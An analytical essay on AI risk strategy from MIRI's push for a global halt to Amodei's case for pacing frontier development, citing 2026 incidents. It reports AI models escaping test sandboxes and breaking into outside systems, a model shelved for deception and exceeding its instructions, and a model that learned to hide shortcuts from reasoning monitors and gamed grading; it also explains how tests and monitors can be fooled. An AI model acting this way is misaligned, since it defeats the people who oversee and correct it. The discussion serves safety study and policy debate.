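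MIRI (2024) adopted a similar aim in a strategy statement the following January. It expected that losing control to smarter-than-human AI would end in human extinction, but saw "a glimmer of hope" in how seriously policymakers had begun to discuss the danger since ChatGPT. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave two reasons for the change. The institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment (the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want) in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to hold back the most advanced AI for a very long time, until the world found a realistic way forward.

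MIRI could favour pursuing such an agreement without thinking it likely. Suppose a million dollars of research would raise the chance of solving alignment in time from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, while the same money spent on persuasion would raise the chance of an agreement from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Even if an agreement saved humanity only half the time, persuasion would do two and a half times as much good.

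In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the institute's new objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, worldwide. MIRI now put policy, communications and governance research ahead of alignment research, though it still supported some alignment work. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier research. One reader of MIRI's announcement welcomed the change but wondered how well the staff would adapt, since the institute might have hired them for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment.

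### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title is a claim about any superintelligence built with something like present methods and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares do not argue that a good superintelligence is impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Developers understand the procedure for adjusting a system's billions of numbers, but not how the resulting numbers produce a particular decision. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe these systems as grown, not crafted.

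Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour while training lasts. Their main analogy is evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because energy-rich food helped them survive and leave descendants. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who had only seen early humans gathering fruit and honey would have struggled to predict that. An AI that learns to be helpful may likewise pick up preferences that happen to go with helpfulness during training, and later satisfy them in ways nobody wanted. Yudkowsky had used tiny smiling faces to make a similar point against Hibbard.

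The next step resembles Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any goal gives an AI a use for the resources people need. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would win any conflict with people, although they cannot say how. Similarly, a beginner playing a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue last that engineers normally learn from failures, but people might not survive even one failure with a superintelligence able to kill everyone. Builders can learn beforehand only from weaker systems, and their methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but may be unable to repair after launch.

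This is the 2001 demand for zero nonrecoverable errors, but Yudkowsky no longer expects anyone to meet it with present methods. The argument also depends less on speed than it did, because even a two-year takeoff would include a first system able to overpower humanity.

Reviewers who took the danger seriously disagreed about how much the book had established. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular in Yudkowsky's circle, accepted the basic argument but was less certain of disaster. He was unconvinced by the book's fictional scenario, in which an AI called Sable makes an abrupt leap in ability and escapes. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, thought the whole argument still depended on such a leap and that its authors hardly defended it any more. If AI improves in steps, she argued, builders can learn from each system how to handle the next. The philosopher Will MacAskill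 objected that an AI with slightly wrong goals need not want to take over. He also thought evolution was a poor comparison for AI training, because developers can test an AI in situations they choose and change its training when they dislike the result.

The strength of Collier's objection depends on how much more capable each model is than the last. If each is 5 per cent more capable, builders will have tested one with at least 95 per cent of the ability needed for a takeover before they build one that has all of it, and the objection is strong. If each is twice as capable, they may have tested nothing above half, and the objection is much weaker. Small steps help less if an AI behaves well because it is waiting until it can take over, since the model at 95 per cent would then look just like a safe one.

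### From evading regulation to demanding it

In 2001 Yudkowsky opposed both regulation and relinquishment, but he has since reversed his position. He and Soares now propose a treaty that would put every large collection of AI chips under international monitoring, so that nobody could keep more than eight of the best 2024 chips unmonitored. The treaty would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient to build, and its members would have to be willing to destroy a data centre in a country that defied them.

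He still thinks that a partial ban favours whoever ignores it, so he wants one that covers the whole world and is backed by force. But the technology has made a ban easier to enforce than he expected. He had thought that growing computing power would eventually let a good hacker build an AI. Today's leading systems instead need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are made by a few companies and housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find these buildings far more easily than they could judge whether a programmer had been honest with an AI. The technology has not made it any easier to persuade rival governments to let the inspectors in.

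A limit on chips would also weaken with time. If better methods each year halve the computing power needed for a given ability, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need about ten in a decade, which is close to the proposed limit of eight. Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research for this reason. This would be much more intrusive, because governments would have to police research as well as chips.

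The old argument that people die each day superintelligence is delayed still applies for anyone who thinks a superintelligence would probably be good. Yudkowsky no longer thinks this, so he does not expect a halt to lead to deaths that a superintelligence would have prevented.

### The case for building carefully

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest recent argument for continuing. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

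But a company's care does not protect anyone from its competitors. Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes good practices attractive enough for others to copy. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

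A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let five companies build powerful AI, and let a disaster at any one of them be enough to ruin everyone. Four of them each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while the careful fifth has a 2 per cent chance. If the companies succeed or fail independently, the chance of avoiding disaster is

0.9⁴ × 0.98 ≈ 64.3%

Without the fifth company, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.9⁴, or 65.6 per cent. A careful company that influences nobody therefore lowers the chance slightly. If its example cuts the risk from each of the other four to 5 per cent, the chance rises to 79.8 per cent. Even a cut from 10 per cent to 9.5 would offset the risk the careful company adds. These invented figures leave out speed, and Amodei admits that a company at the front accelerates the whole field.

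In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that good practice can make the risk small, and complains that Amodei asserts that it can without arguing for it. He agrees that safeguards prevent most of the problems with today's systems, but considers the standard Anthropic holds up to others "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. In the example above, if the best available practice left each company with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, five companies that all adopted it would have only a 3 per cent chance of avoiding one. Mowshowitz also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for being in front.

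Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, especially in medicine, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Like OpenAI's old promise to stop competing, this leaves the decision to the company that would lose the most by stopping.

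### What the companies held back in 2026

Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay before this one, that companies must improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer. By then OpenAI had slowed down once and was about to do so again.

In July an unreleased OpenAI model had got out of the isolated environment where the company was testing it and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement of 18 August, the company cited this incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of danger on its scale for cyberattacks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it was also moving resources to safety.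 The main delays of the year were:

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its newest model, and its largest planned training run | The July incident and Astra's possible skill at cyberattacks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
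| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was deceptive and went beyond its instructions |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next models | The company wanted better security and alignment first |

OpenAI described its general approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it in detail. While a model is still in research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet think that alignment alone can prevent harm. When employees use the model for ordinary work, and later when the public does, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on filters that block dangerous requests. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a review before each new stage. If the evidence is insufficient,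 the company may stop training or withhold the model.

The company also wants to write "safety cases", which are structured arguments from evidence that an activity is safe enough, already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce documentation of this kind before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, much as Yudkowsky did in 2002 when he resolved not to proceed until he knew it was safe. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. It continues to train models in the meantime, which Yudkowsky would not do.

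OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company acting on what its tests found. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and would go further than users had asked without checking back. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

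How reassuring this is depends on what the developers changed between the two models. Suppose that half of all candidate models are deceptive, that honest ones always pass the test, and that the test catches 80 per cent of the deceptive ones. A model that passes then has about a 17 per cent chance of being deceptive. If the developers respond to a failure with training that teaches some models to hide the signs, the test might catch only 40 per cent of the deceptive ones, and the chance would rise to about 38 per cent. A pass after each round of such training is therefore weaker evidence that the model is honest, and the model is safer only if the training removed the deception itself.

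Anthropic's delay was to last at least six weeks. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) lists other measures the company announced with the delay. More than 100 technical staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved. Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones.

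These measures are demanding, but they may not delay dangerous capabilities by much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would put them off by a median of two or three days. Competition also limits how long one company can wait. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in one six-week delay and nearly all of it in two, unless its rivals also waited.

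### Who should set the pace

In July 2026, 1,171 people from frontier AI companies asked for help with that problem in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want the world to have the option of slowing down, but do not say when to use it.

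Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, and outsiders would test and audit their work. Outside experts called embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, with access much like an employee's. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, perhaps by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government could also block training that was too risky. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

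The speed limit is much like the controlled ascent of 2001, except that it applies to companies. It therefore works whatever the AI wants, as long as people can still make the AI wait. It also gives people weeks to examine the AI. Nothing in the essay shows that Amodei took the idea from Yudkowsky.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who writes about the manifestos of technology executives, questions whether the industry should set the pace of AI development. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that slow its rivals. This is a good reason to let governments set and enforce the rules, but it does not show that a slower pace would be bad, or that Anthropic's own delay, which gave its rivals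 time to catch up, was self-serving.

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would win. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that a slowdown would hold China back too. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods and models, so they would have less to copy or steal if American models were less advanced. This argument is strongest while China is behind. If a Chinese company caught up, it would have little left to copy, and an American slowdown would let it take the lead.

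### How fast AI improves itself

Whether to halt or build carefully depends heavily on the premises of the 2001 argument, and there is now some evidence about them. The first premise was that an AI able to rewrite its own design might go from human-level ability to far beyond it within weeks or hours.

No AI has done this. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster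 Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

Both accounts may be true, though they are hard to reconcile. AI could be responsible for much of the recent progress without speeding up progress overall, if improvements had also become harder to find. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking later, and about recent work. The October report is better evidence about the rate of progress because it refers to measurements.

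Its figure for code changes also shows why a steady rate might not last. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and gives no help with the rest, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If the 12 per cent of changes that needed no human count as 12 per cent of the work, the factor is only 1.14. At 50 per cent it is 2, at 90 per cent it is 10, and at 99 per cent it is 100, so most of the acceleration comes when people are no longer needed for the last few tasks. The formula is too simple, because AI also helps with work that people steer, and because research needs experiments that take time on expensive computers. But it explains how years of steady progress could come before a sudden change, which is what Yudkowsky meant his comparison with Fermi's reactor to explain.

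All the contributors to the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If they are right, people have very little time to prepare, but a takeoff that starts in 2027 could still last months or years.

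Developers have spent years studying models that match people at some tasks and fail at others. This counts against Yudkowsky's forecast that far more capable AI would replace roughly human-level AI almost as soon as it appeared, but not against his advice to design for a fast takeoff, which he offered as a margin of safety. The delays of 2026 were possible only because progress has been slow enough for people to interrupt it.

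### Whether one system will dominate

Yudkowsky's second premise was that the first AI to surpass human level could gain nearly absolute power. To do so, it would need a large enough lead over both people and other AIs.

The leading public models are almost level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Eight days later Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it. Hanson's side of the 2008 debate predicted this pattern, in which several competitors keep catching up with one another.

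The index covers only released models, and an unreleased one could be well ahead. A tie also does not protect anyone if all the leading AIs are dangerous. Every leading company then has to get alignment right, which strengthens the case for laws that bind them all. If AI research accelerates sharply, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable than it is now. Near-ties between models that still depend on human researchers do not show how large a lead will be once those researchers are no longer needed.

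### Goals and hidden reasoning

The third premise, that an AI's goals come from its design, needs some revision because developers now shape goals mainly through training. But its main implication, that intelligence alone does not make an AI good, has held up well. GPT-6.1 Astra was very capable, and its abilities did not make it honest, so it gives no support to Yudkowsky's early belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good. Still, training has given most released models roughly the manners their developers wanted, which fits MacAskill's view that imperfect control is much better than none. Neither fact shows what a model would do if it no longer needed anyone's approval.

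In 2001 Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI could probably hide unFriendly thoughts from them. Modern models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. This written reasoning is a little like the readable summaries of its thoughts that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to store.

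*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes how easily developers can lose this advantage. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The model openly discussed 61 per cent fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

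The result is strong evidence that concealment can arise by accident, and that penalising bad thoughts may teach a model not to write them down. It is much weaker evidence of scheming, because the model was taking shortcuts on its tasks and nothing suggests it was planning to deceive its developers for some later purpose. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests that tempted it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The accident also supports the companies' method, because Google discovered the problem by training a model and measuring the result. Google cites the problem as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

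### Errors that nobody can undo

The last premise was that some errors would be impossible to correct. So far the developers have corrected their errors, or at least survived them. When an OpenAI model reached the internet on 20 September, the company's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. It has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These response times are good for a model that people can still switch off, but in a takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky imagined in 2001, two and a half hours might have been too long.

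Experience with present models can help improve them and show whether a particular training method produces deception, but it cannot show whether a method will work on an AI able to defeat its builders, because nobody has built one. Under a statistical rule of thumb, if something has occurred in none of n cases, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. If developers had found and corrected 100 serious faults and none had proved permanent, they could put the rate of permanent faults below 3 per cent. The rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, so the 3 per cent figure would not apply to a fault in a model that can copy itself beyond its developers' reach.
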